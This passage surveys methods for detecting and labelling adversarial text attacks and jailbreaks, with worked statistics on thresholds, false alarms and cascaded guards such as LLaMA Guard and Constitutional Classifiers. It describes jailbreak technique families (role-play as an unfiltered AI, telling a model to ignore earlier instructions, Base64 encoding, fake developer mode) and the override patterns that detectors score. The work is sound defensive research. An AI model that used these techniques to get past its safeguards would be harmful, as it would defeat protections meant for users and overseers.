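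The training data included four attacks. DeepWordBug misspells words, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace them, and SCPN paraphrases whole sentences. The texts came from three film-review datasets and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. The researchers trained a specific detector for each combination of attack and dataset, and one general detector on all the data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the datasets. Each test had equal numbers of normal and altered texts.

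| Attack | Specific detectors | General detector |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| TextFooler | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| SCPN | 92.0% | 93.3% |

The general detector was more accurate than the specific detectors in 10 of the 15 combinations. It also did fairly well on three attacks that were not in its training data but made similar kinds of edits. Some of its small advantage may come from having more training text, because it was trained on text from all four datasets while each specific detector was trained on one.

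A general detector also makes false alarms easier to control. An operator with only specific detectors would have to run all four on every input. If each flagged 5% of benign texts and their errors were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. In practice their errors would overlap more, so the total would be lower, but it would still exceed 5% unless they all flagged the same texts.

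Wang and colleagues call the general detector's output the "degree of anomaly". It is an adversarial score rather than an anomaly score, because the detector learned it from examples of attacks. In a sample of 1,000 texts, almost all scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason to set the threshold at 0.5, since moving it a little changes few decisions. For the same reason, raising the threshold moderately won't prevent many false alarms. This could matter on MNLI, where the detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 13% of normal sentences.

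The number of examples a detector needs depends on the attack. As the training set grew to 100 altered texts, a specific detector's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 95.0% on DeepWordBug but only from 67.0% to 74.6% on TextFooler, where it kept improving up to about 4,000 texts. DeepWordBug's misspellings create strings that rarely occur in normal text, while TextFooler's synonyms are harder to detect because they are real words that don't quite fit the sentence.

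### Naming the attack program

The 2022 TCAB collection extends detection to attack labelling, which means deciding whether a text is clean or, if not, which of a known, finite set of methods produced it. Asthana and colleagues reasoned that many attackers will use whatever public program is convenient, so a defender can learn to recognise the common ones.

They ran twelve attack methods from two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, against three models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each fine-tuned on six datasets. Three datasets contain film reviews or tweets about climate change, labelled by sentiment, and three contain online comments labelled as abusive or not. The researchers kept the 1.5 million attempts that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. They put all altered versions of a text in the same data split so that a labeller was not tested on variants of its training texts.

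Their labeller starts with an embedding from a fine-tuned BERT model and adds three sets of features:

- Text features are the character counts and other surface statistics described earlier.
- Language-model features measure how awkward or ungrammatical the wording is.
- Target-model features come from the classifier under attack. They include its output probabilities, internal activations and gradients, and how strongly each word influences its output.

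Logistic regression or boosted trees then combine the features. Averaged over all datasets and target models, accuracy was 91.7% for detecting attacks and 66.7% for identifying the attack type. The next table gives the results for attacks on RoBERTa, where the detection results come from boosted trees using all the features.

| Dataset | Detection | Labelling, BERT alone | Labelling, all features, logistic regression | Labelling, all features, boosted trees |
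|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 91.8% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| IMDB | 97.3% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.0% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia | 92.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 56.7% |
| Hatebase | 93.3% | 58.2% | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| Civil Comments | 90.5% | 60.0% | 62.4% | 64.2% |

With boosted trees, the extra features raised labelling accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points over BERT alone, but detection by only 2.4. Both toolkits include TextBugger, which the researchers counted as one class, so there were twelve classes in total, eleven attacks and clean text. Random guessing would be right 8.33% of the time. On IMDB and Wikipedia the figure should be nearer 9%, because the IGA attack never succeeded there, leaving eleven classes.

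### Why naming is harder than noticing

A labeller usually computes one total zₖ for each class and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all the classes j.

Suppose the totals are 1 for clean text, 2 for a misspelling attack and 1.8 for a word-replacement attack. The probabilities are then 17%, 46% and 37%. The text has an 83% probability of being an attack, but the most likely type, misspelling, has a probability below 50%. Detection uses only the combined probability of the attack classes, so confusing one attack with another does not affect it.

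Such confusions are common because several programs make the same kind of edit. The misspelling "amateirish" came from Pruthi, a method named after its author. DeepWordBug can also replace one letter with another, so it could have produced the same sentence, and no feature of the text would distinguish the two programs.

If a labeller reliably sorts texts into g groups of classes but guesses within each group, its average accuracy over K classes is g/K. With eight groups and twelve classes, that is 66.7%, the same as the TCAB average. The real errors are doubtless less regular, but a labeller with this score could be unable to separate several similar attack programs.

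Some of the successes may also depend on the toolkit. The four OpenAttack methods changed more words, on average, than any of the TextAttack methods. A labeller could guess the toolkit from the number of words changed, which would narrow the choice of method. That clue would be less useful if an attacker changed the toolkit's settings.

### Balanced classes and lost meanings

The TCAB figures are balanced accuracies, which average the share of correct answers in each class. Asthana and colleagues also evened out the class sizes by repeating examples from the smaller classes. Repetition stops the labeller from ignoring a rare attack but adds no new examples of it. On Hatebase, for instance, the Genetic attack succeeded only about 800 times across all three target models.

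Balancing also makes clean text count for only one twelfth of the labelling score. A labeller that named every attack correctly but mistook every clean text for an attack would score 11/12, or about 92%. On a real website, where most posts are clean, it would wrongly flag most posts. The labelling figures are therefore a poor measure of false alarms.

Human readers gave only about half the altered sentiment texts their original label, so the detection figures also count as successes some flagged sentences that the classifier labelled correctly. Suppose a detector catches 92 of 100 altered texts, and only 50 of the 100 kept their label. It catches between 84% and 100% of the 50 attacks that matter, depending on how many of the eight misses are among them. The published averages are compatible with any figure in that range.

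Not all the other texts reversed their meaning. Five people rated each text on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a positive or negative label as lost if the median rating was exactly in the middle. Some of these texts may just be ambiguous. Lost meanings matter less for identifying the attack type, because the same program altered the text whether or not the result works as an attack.

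### Naming techniques in jailbreaks

TCAB's labels are certain because its creators ran the attack programs. A jailbreak written by a person has no such record, so its label is a judgement about the technique. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students in Rome try to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by hand, using seven families of technique:

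| Family | Example | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Asking the model to play an unfiltered AI | 696 |
| Conflicting goals | Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions | 624 |
| Cognitive overload | Splitting a request into pieces for the model to reassemble | 289 |
| Persuasion | Claiming that the request is urgent | 250 |
| Data poisoning | Starting innocently and becoming gradually more harmful | 198 |
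| Encoding and obfuscation | Writing the request in Base64 | 139 |
| Privilege escalation | Claiming that the model is in developer mode | 100 |

These counts add up to 2,296, but only 1,254 dialogues used any technique. Those dialogues therefore average at least 1.8 families each, and keeping only one family per dialogue would discard at least 45% of the labels.

The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 detect jailbreaks. They used 91 dialogues in which the attack had succeeded, leaving out attempts to extract or override the system prompt. GPT-5 received the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It recognised 60 attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 dialogues and hurt in two. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

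However, all 91 dialogues were attacks. A long list of jailbreak techniques may have made GPT-5 more likely to call anything a jailbreak, and a detector that never answered "benign" would have scored 100%. The experiment would need benign dialogues to show that GPT-5 became better at telling them apart from attacks. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, so it may fit these dialogues better than others.

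Naming the techniques was much harder. In a second test, GPT-5 received the whole conversation except the assistant's last reply. It identified an average of 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques one level down, the figures were 14% and 20%. Giarrusso and colleagues report only recall, arguing that blocking benign prompts is less serious than missing attacks. Recall doesn't measure how many wrong techniques GPT-5 also named.

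### When an attack combines techniques

A prompt that asks a chatbot to play an unrestricted AI and gives the actual request in Base64 fits two of the seven attack families. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) noted that jailbreaks often combine techniques, and later taxonomies handle these combinations differently.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, assigns each attack one type from a taxonomy of four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) present the taxonomy in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, arguing that overlapping categories make annotators disagree and comparisons between organisations unstable. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) use it to classify each attack by its dominant mechanism,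 and they label the hazard, or type of harm, separately. A Base64-encoded request for weapon-making instructions would have encoding as its mechanism and weapons as its hazard.

A single label per prompt works for a benchmark, because its creators know how they made each prompt and can count it once. A detector has only the finished text, so it has to infer which technique dominates. If the combined prompt above is labeled as role-play, a count of encoding attacks will miss it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead has a class for mixed attacks. This avoids choosing a dominant technique, but the label no longer identifies which techniques the attacker combined.

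A multi-label classifier keeps that information by computing a separate logistic probability for each technique. Suppose the combined prompt has totals of 2.2 for role-play, 1.7 for encoding and −2 for persuasion:

| Technique | Softmax | Separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 62% | 90% |
| Encoding | 37% | 85% |
| Persuasion | 1% | 12% |

Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so when a text combines role-play and encoding, the output looks like uncertainty between the two. A separate probability for each technique can correctly indicate that both are present. However, someone then has to label every technique in every training example, which takes more work and gives annotators more chances to disagree.

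### When no label fits

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* also describes listing every jailbreak technique as impossible. Even a careful taxonomy leaves attacks out. For example, the MLCommons benchmark excludes attacks spread over several turns, and Giarrusso and colleagues needed two categories outside their seven families, one for automatically generated triggers and one for 110 plain requests that used no technique, seven of which succeeded. A labeller that has to choose from a fixed list will give an input that fits none of its categories the wrong label or mark it as clean.

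A reject option lets the labeller withhold a name when the best one is too doubtful. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and sending the text to a person costs c. If the highest class probability is p_max, naming the attack has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, so the labeller should refer the text whenever

1 − p_max > c.

In the earlier example, the misspelling attack had the highest probability, 46%, so naming it would be wrong with probability 0.54. If a person's review is counted as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong name, the labeller should withhold the name, because 0.54 is more than 0.3. The detector can still flag the text, since the probability of some attack is 83%. Separating the two decisions lets the system block an input when the attack type is uncertain.

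Checking for low confidence will miss some new types of attack, because softmax probabilities have to add up to 1 over the known classes even if none of them fits. For example, a labeller trained only on GCG suffixes, persuasion and clean text might give a Base64 request a 95% probability of being a GCG suffix, because the request's strange characters resemble that class more than the other two.

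The Mahalanobis distance from an input's embedding to its predicted class can catch some new attacks that are mislabelled as known ones. If a Base64 request is labelled as GCG but lies farther from that class than almost all known GCG prompts, the labeller can reject the label despite its high probability. A strict distance limit will also reject unusual examples of known attacks, and a new attack that closely resembles an old one will still get the old label.

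### Uses for a label

An operator can use attack-type labels to decide how to handle flagged text. Text that appears to contain Base64 can be decoded and run through the detector again, while a suspected misspelling attack can go to a spelling checker. This requires only broad categories, so confusing DeepWordBug with Pruthi would do no harm because both misspell words, but confusing a misspelling attack with a synonym attack would send the text to the wrong tool.

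Asthana and colleagues propose a related task, attack localisation, which identifies the altered words or characters so that the defender can repair them. Some repairs work even when the defender doesn't know the attack type. Wang and colleagues corrected the spelling in film-review phrases altered by their four attacks, then translated the phrases into another language and back. This raised BERT's average accuracy on the phrases from 34.9% to 71.2%. None of the three other repairs they tried beat back-translation by more than one percentage point on any attack, so knowing the attack type would have helped very little in choosing a repair.

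Developers can also use attack-type labels to decide which weaknesses in a model to concentrate on fixing. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacks with the highest average success rates were role-play and template jailbreaks, along with prompts that wrap the request in a set format or schema. The benchmark's labels are reliable enough for this purpose because its creators assigned them when they built the attacks.

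For tracing campaigns, the pattern over many inputs matters more than any one label. 0din's *Taxonomies Tab*, the documentation for a catalogue of jailbreak reports, describes using technique tags to follow which attacks are becoming more or less common. An operator can do the same with an imperfect labeller if its error rates are known. Suppose it gives the name GCG to 60% of GCG attacks and 4% of other attacks. If it gives that name to 152 of 1,000 attacks, the true share s satisfies

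0.60s + 0.04(1 − s) = 0.152,

so s is 0.20, or 200 attacks. A sudden rise from 5% to 20% could indicate a campaign, even though many individual labels are wrong. It would be weak evidence about who is responsible, because anyone can download a public attack program.

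## Choosing a threshold and counting false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign text. The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. In the small AUROC example from the first section, the attacks scored 9, 7 and 4 and the benign inputs scored 6, 3, 2 and 1. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these points:

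| Flag scores above | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the FPR on the horizontal axis, the curve has a height of 2/3 until the FPR reaches 1/4, and a height of 1 from there on. The area under it is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 11/12, which matches the share of pairs in which the attack scored higher.

An operator who sets the threshold at a quantile of benign scores chooses the point on this curve where the FPR equals the budget, but only approximately, because the calibration texts are a sample. Suppose the threshold is the third-highest of 200 benign scores, so that two of them, or 1%, exceed it. If new benign inputs come from the same source, the true FPR of such a threshold averages about 1.5% and has a 6% chance of exceeding 3%. With 20,000 calibration texts and 200 scores above the threshold, the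 true FPR would almost certainly be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

### The best detector for a given budget

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule catches the most attacks for a given false positive rate. Let p₀(x) be the probability that a benign input is the text x, and p₁(x) the probability that an attack is x. The best detector flags x when

p₁(x)/p₀(x) > τ,

with τ chosen so that the FPR equals the budget. No other rule with the same FPR or a lower one has a higher TPR.

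An invented example with four kinds of prompt shows why:

| Kind of prompt | Share of benign prompts | Share of attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Role-play | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Pasted error message | 3% | 1% | 0.3 |
| String of symbols | 2% | 19% | 9.5 |

If the false positive rate (FPR) can be at most 5%, flagging role-play prompts is the best choice. It uses the full 5% and catches 60% of the attacks, or 12 percentage points of true positive rate (TPR) for every point of FPR. Using any of that 5% to flag another kind of prompt would catch fewer attacks.

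A score built from benign text alone depends only on p₀, so it flags whatever is rarest among benign prompts. Here those are the strings of symbols and the error messages, which also use up the 5% budget but contain only 20% of the attacks. The benign-only score would match the optimum if attacks were equally likely to be any text, because the ratio would then depend on p₀ alone. Hu and colleagues made roughly that assumption about the tokens in a suffix.

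A classifier trained on labelled examples estimates the ratio, since the odds it gives to an attack are the ratio multiplied by the odds of an attack in the training data. However, it learns p₁ from collected attacks, and the Neyman-Pearson rule is optimal only for the mix of attacks that p₁ describes. If attackers switched from role-play to error messages, the ratios in the table would change and flagging role-play would no longer be the best rule.

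### Equal AUROC, unequal detection

Two detectors with the same AUROC can be very different to use. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Attack scores have a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for detector A, and a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 2 for detector B. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90.

| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
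|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 61% |
| 5% | 34% | 73% |
| 10% | 62% | 79% |
| 20% | 88% | 84% |
| 30% | 97% | 88% |

Detector A gives nearly all attacks moderately high scores, but many benign inputs score in the same range. Detector B gives some attacks extremely high scores and others ordinary ones. B is better for blocking prompts automatically, while A is better as a lightweight first check when flagging 30% of traffic is acceptable, because at that threshold it misses only 3% of attacks.

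### Precision when attacks are rare

The drop in precision when attacks are rare follows from a formula, in which π is the prevalence:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran two versions of LLaMA Guard on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were suffix attacks and 16,573 were benign. Version 1 had a precision of 0.77 and a TPR of 0.85. They don't give its FPR, but it can be calculated from these figures. The guard caught about 0.85 × 724 ≈ 615 attacks, so it flagged about 615/0.77 ≈ 799 prompts. The other 184 flagged prompts were benign, so the FPR was about 184/16,573 ≈ 1.1%. The same calculation for version 2, which had a precision of 0.81 and a TPR of 0.67, gives an FPR of about 0.7%. Both FPRs are calculated from rounded figures, as are the values in the next table, which keeps version 1's TPR and FPR fixed and changes only the prevalence.

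| Prevalence | Precision | Attacks among 1,000 flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 900 |
| 4.2% (the test stream) | 77% | 770 |
| 1% | 44% | 440 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 70 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 8 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 13 of every 14 flagged prompts would be false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at the same prevalence and TPR, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.085%.

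Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 4.2% because toxic and unsafe inputs typically make up 3% to 10% of large chat logs. But an abusive message isn't a suffix attack, and suffix attacks are probably much rarer than that in ordinary traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also sampled the benign prompts to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, so the guard's false positive rate on everyday prompts may differ.

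### How many benign inputs a test needs

A false positive rate below 0.1% is hard to measure. If the true rate is f, the chance of getting no false alarms in n independent benign inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1% and n = 3,000 that chance is 5%. A detector that raises no false alarms in 3,000 benign inputs could therefore still have an FPR of about 0.1%, and the test only rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/n:

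| Benign inputs, none flagged | Highest FPR compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The Reflex-Guard filter flagged none of its 2,000 benign test prompts at a threshold of 0.03, but it could flag up to 0.15% of similar benign prompts. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks, a false alarm rate of 0.15% would produce more false alarms than attacks.

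A false positive rate estimated from only a few false alarms is imprecise. If a detector flags three of 3,000 benign inputs, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. This interval also assumes that the inputs are independent. Three thousand prompts written from ten templates, or sent by ten users, provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones.

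### Calibration and thresholds tuned for F1

Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A detector is calibrated if the scores match how often inputs are attacks, so that 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 are attacks. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's total z by a constant T, fitted on held-out examples, before converting it to a probability. With T = 2, for example, a z of 3 gives a probability of 82% instead of 95%.

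A calibrated probability lets the operator derive the threshold from costs. If a false alarm costs a and a missed attack costs m, flagging an input with probability p of being an attack is worthwhile when (1 − p)a < pm, or

p > a/(a + m).

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1% predicted probability of attack. That threshold is meaningless if the classifier is overconfident or if attacks are far more common in the calibration set than in use. The quantile method avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

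Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, which depends on the balance of attacks and benign inputs in the test. For example, a strict threshold might have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1%, while a loose one might have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%.

| Test set | F1, strict threshold | F1, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 100 benign | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 100 attacks, 9,900 benign | 0.46 | 0.08 |

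On the balanced set, the loose threshold scores better because the 30 extra attacks it catches outweigh its 20 false alarms. On the second set, it raises 1,980 false alarms and scores much worse. This also explains how the windowed perplexity detector in the earlier tests of CPD could get its best F1 by flagging nearly everything. On the stream with 4.2% attacks, doing so would give an F1 of only 0.08.

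### One set of detectors, four tests

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several families of detector on four test sets. They measured TPR at fixed false positive rates and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts. Their simplest detector is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count single words and pairs of words and give more weight to those that occur in few prompts. A second applies logistic regression to embeddings from BGE, a small embedding model. They also fine-tuned two larger language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as classifiers.

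They also designed the Instruction Boundary Violation Score (IBVS), which adds up fixed weights for signs that a prompt is trying to override the instructions above it:

| Sign | Weight |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore or replace earlier instructions | 3.6 |
| Imitating a system or developer message | 3.1 |
| Encoding, disguise or evasion of filters | 2.8 |
| Risky use of tools | 1.8 |
| Giving the model a new role | 1.2 |
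| Harmful topics, such as malware | 0.9 |
| Step-by-step phrasing, if other signs are present | 0.4 |

Certain combinations of signs add extra points, while harmless contexts such as homework or a discussion of prompt injection subtract up to 1.2 each. A prompt that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and output a secret word in Base64 gets 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, or 8.4 in total. A request for help with a privilege-escalation exploit and hiding the evidence gets only 0.9, because it contains no attempt to override anything. The rules record which signs they found, so a reviewer can trace any score to the wording that produced it.

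Akinrele and Gowda used IBVS to supplement other detectors. One hybrid, called "boost", uses it to recheck prompts for which the BGE classifier's result is uncertain. Another feeds RoBERTa's probability and the IBVS components into a small logistic regression.

All the detectors learned from the same 694 prompts, of which 504 were attacks. The sources were AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a prompt-injection dataset from the company Deepset. Since AdvBench consists of harmful requests in plain language, "attack" covers both harmful topics and manipulation in this training set. Akinrele and Gowda repeated the training on three random splits and tested each detector on four sets:

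- The same-source set has 109 attacks and 40 benign prompts from the training collections.
- The broad set has 384 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
- The hard-negative set has 339 injections and 339 benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks.
- The standard injection set has 1,993 attacks and 1,993 benign prompts from a benchmark by Qualifire.

The table gives macro-F1 followed by TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over the three splits.

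| Detector | Same-source | Broad | Hard-negative | Standard injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.60 / 28% | 0.50 / 11% | 0.81 / 23% | 0.67 / 4% |
| BGE | 0.83 / 51% | 0.72 / 19% | 0.61 / 1% | 0.72 / 6% |
| BGE with IBVS boost | 0.84 / 51% | 0.73 / 19% | 0.65 / 1% | 0.73 / 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 / 55% | 0.75 / 44% | 0.64 / 11% | 0.64 / 10% |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 / 74% | 0.75 / 34% | 0.73 / 35% | 0.64 / 10% |
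| RoBERTa with IBVS components | 0.95 / 56% | 0.75 / 46% | 0.61 / 28% | 0.64 / 12% |

The detector with the highest macro-F1 differs by test set. RoBERTa and its IBVS hybrid tie for best on the same-source set, DeBERTa narrowly leads on the broad set, TF-IDF leads on the hard negatives, and the BGE hybrid leads on the standard injections. At a false positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa leads on the same-source set and the hard negatives, while the RoBERTa-IBVS hybrid leads on the broad set and the standard injections.

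The ROC curves of TF-IDF and DeBERTa cross on the hard negatives. TF-IDF has the higher AUROC, 0.92 against DeBERTa's 0.88, and at an FPR of 10% it catches 75% of attacks while DeBERTa catches 64%. At an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa catches 35% and TF-IDF 23%. DeBERTa's lead at 1% is uncertain, because its TPR there had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over the three splits. At an FPR of 5%, the standard deviation was 37 points.

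The small sets are another reason for caution. With 339 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% allows three false alarms. With the 40 benign prompts in the same-source set, it allows none, and by the rule above, no false alarms in 40 is compatible with a true FPR of 7%. The standard injection set allows 19, so it is the most reliable of the four sets at an FPR of 1%. On that set, none of the trained detectors in the table catches more than 12% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, and even at 10% the best catches just under 48%.

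IBVS helped less than the paper's summary of "modest but consistent gains in certain regimes" suggests. Adding its components to RoBERTa raised the TPR at 1% by two percentage points on both the broad set and the standard injections, which is within the variation between splits. On the hard negatives it rose by 17 points, but macro-F1 and the TPR at 10% fell. With the total IBVS score instead of its components, the TPR at 1% on the hard negatives was 10%, slightly below that of plain RoBERTa. On the standard injections, the boosted BGE hybrid has the same AUROC as BGE alone and the same TPR at all three false positive rates. Its higher macro-F1 comes from different decisions at one threshold, not from ranking the prompts better.

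An off-the-shelf detector showed the same dependence on the test set. Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner without retraining it. On the standard injections, it had a macro-F1 of 0.72 and caught 33% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, more than any of their own detectors. On the hard negatives, it caught 0.3% of attacks at the same FPR.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect, but did not test, that poor calibration causes much of the weakness at low false positive rates. Poor calibration in the usual sense can't explain their figures at 1%, 5% and 10%, because they read those off each test set's ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling changes the probabilities but keeps the order, so it would leave these figures the same. A detector that catches 1% of attacks at an FPR of 1% ranks many benign prompts above nearly all the attacks, and it needs better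 features or training data.

Calibration could well explain some of the macro-F1 results. The researchers chose each macro-F1 threshold on a validation set with 108 attacks and 41 benign prompts, then applied it to test sets with equal numbers of each and quite different texts. A threshold that suited the validation set may be much too low or too high for the test sets. An operator who wanted a low false positive rate would face the same problem. The published TPRs are for a threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 1% on the test set, and 41 benign prompts are too few to set that threshold in advance.

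### A cheap check before an expensive one

To save computation, a system can run a slow, accurate detector only on inputs that a faster one flags. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on their stream of 17,297 prompts, with CPD, the running sum of token entropies, as the first detector and LLaMA Guard as the second. The system accepts any prompt whose CPD score is below a threshold, and LLaMA Guard classifies the rest.

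| System | Precision | TPR | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | None |
| With CPD gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| With perplexity gate, 5-token windows | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | None |
| With CPD gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| With perplexity gate, 10-token windows | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

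LLaMA Guard 1 took an average of 0.55 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor, so the 7,301 calls that CPD saved amount to about 67 minutes out of 2.6 hours. The reported savings somewhat favor CPD, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the threshold that saved the most calls among all those whose F1 rounded to the best value. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, CPD saved 22.3% of the calls for version 1 and 16.7% for version 2.

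F1 stayed level or rose slightly, but the TPR fell. For version 1, the drop from 0.85 to 0.82 corresponds to roughly 20 attacks that the guard would have caught but the gate didn't pass on. Improving the guard couldn't recover them, because the system's TPR can't exceed the gate's. If the two detectors missed attacks independently, a gate that passes on 95% of attacks to a guard that catches 85% would give a TPR of about 81%. However, a benign prompt now causes a false alarm only if both detectors flag it. Judging from the rounded figures, false alarms fell from about 180 to about 140, which is why F1 went up.

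The gate has to be very permissive to keep the losses this small. Nearly 10,000 prompts still reached LLaMA Guard 1, and since the stream contained only 724 attacks, these must have included at least 56% of the benign prompts. This threshold would be unusable for blocking prompts, but a false alarm at the gate takes only half a second of computing time.

This test could not reveal a more serious drawback of the gate, because every attack in the stream had an optimised suffix, which CPD is designed to detect. A harmful request rewritten as persuasion may leave the prompt's entropy unchanged. LLaMA Guard classifies prompts by their meaning and might catch such a request, but a CPD gate would often prevent the request from reaching it. Adding a gate designed for one kind of attack can therefore weaken protection against all the others, even while the measured F1 stays the same.

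### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a two-stage design to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system. Its first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot's own internal activations, which costs almost nothing to run. It follows the conversation token by token, including the model's reply. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange as well. The final score combines both:

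z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe's score therefore still affects the result after it triggers the second stage, whereas CPD's score no longer does once a prompt reaches LLaMA Guard. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than using either alone. An attack that scores too low on the probe still never reaches the second classifier, although the probe keeps checking as the reply continues.

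Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The test was a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. In a million queries, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The paper puts the added computation at about 1%.

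The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system refused, including any attacks it caught, so it isn't a false positive rate. Even if every refused query was benign, though, the FPR would be only slightly above 0.05%. The figure also limits how common the targeted attacks can have been. If they had made up 0.1% of queries and the system had caught 85% of them, it would have refused at least 0.085% of queries. Precision is unknown because the paper doesn't report how many refused queries were attacks.

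Cunningham and colleagues compare their result with the 0.38% reported for an earlier version of the system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. A conversation can contain many queries, each with its own chance of a refusal, so the two rates aren't measured in the same units. The newer paper also contains a closer comparison, with rates on production queries for four designs:

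| Design | Queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this measure, the final design refuses about a third fewer queries than the older one, but more than the two designs in between. Its main advantage is that it needs much less compute. The table also shows how well thresholds carry over between sources of text. For the first two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the same thresholds flagged 0.073% and 0.038%, both below the target, though one rate was nearly twice the other.

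Later safeguards cover more subjects and intervene much more often. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards on Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A session, like a conversation, can contain many queries, so the rate per session can be much higher than the rate per query. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 1% of 20-query sessions would trigger one.

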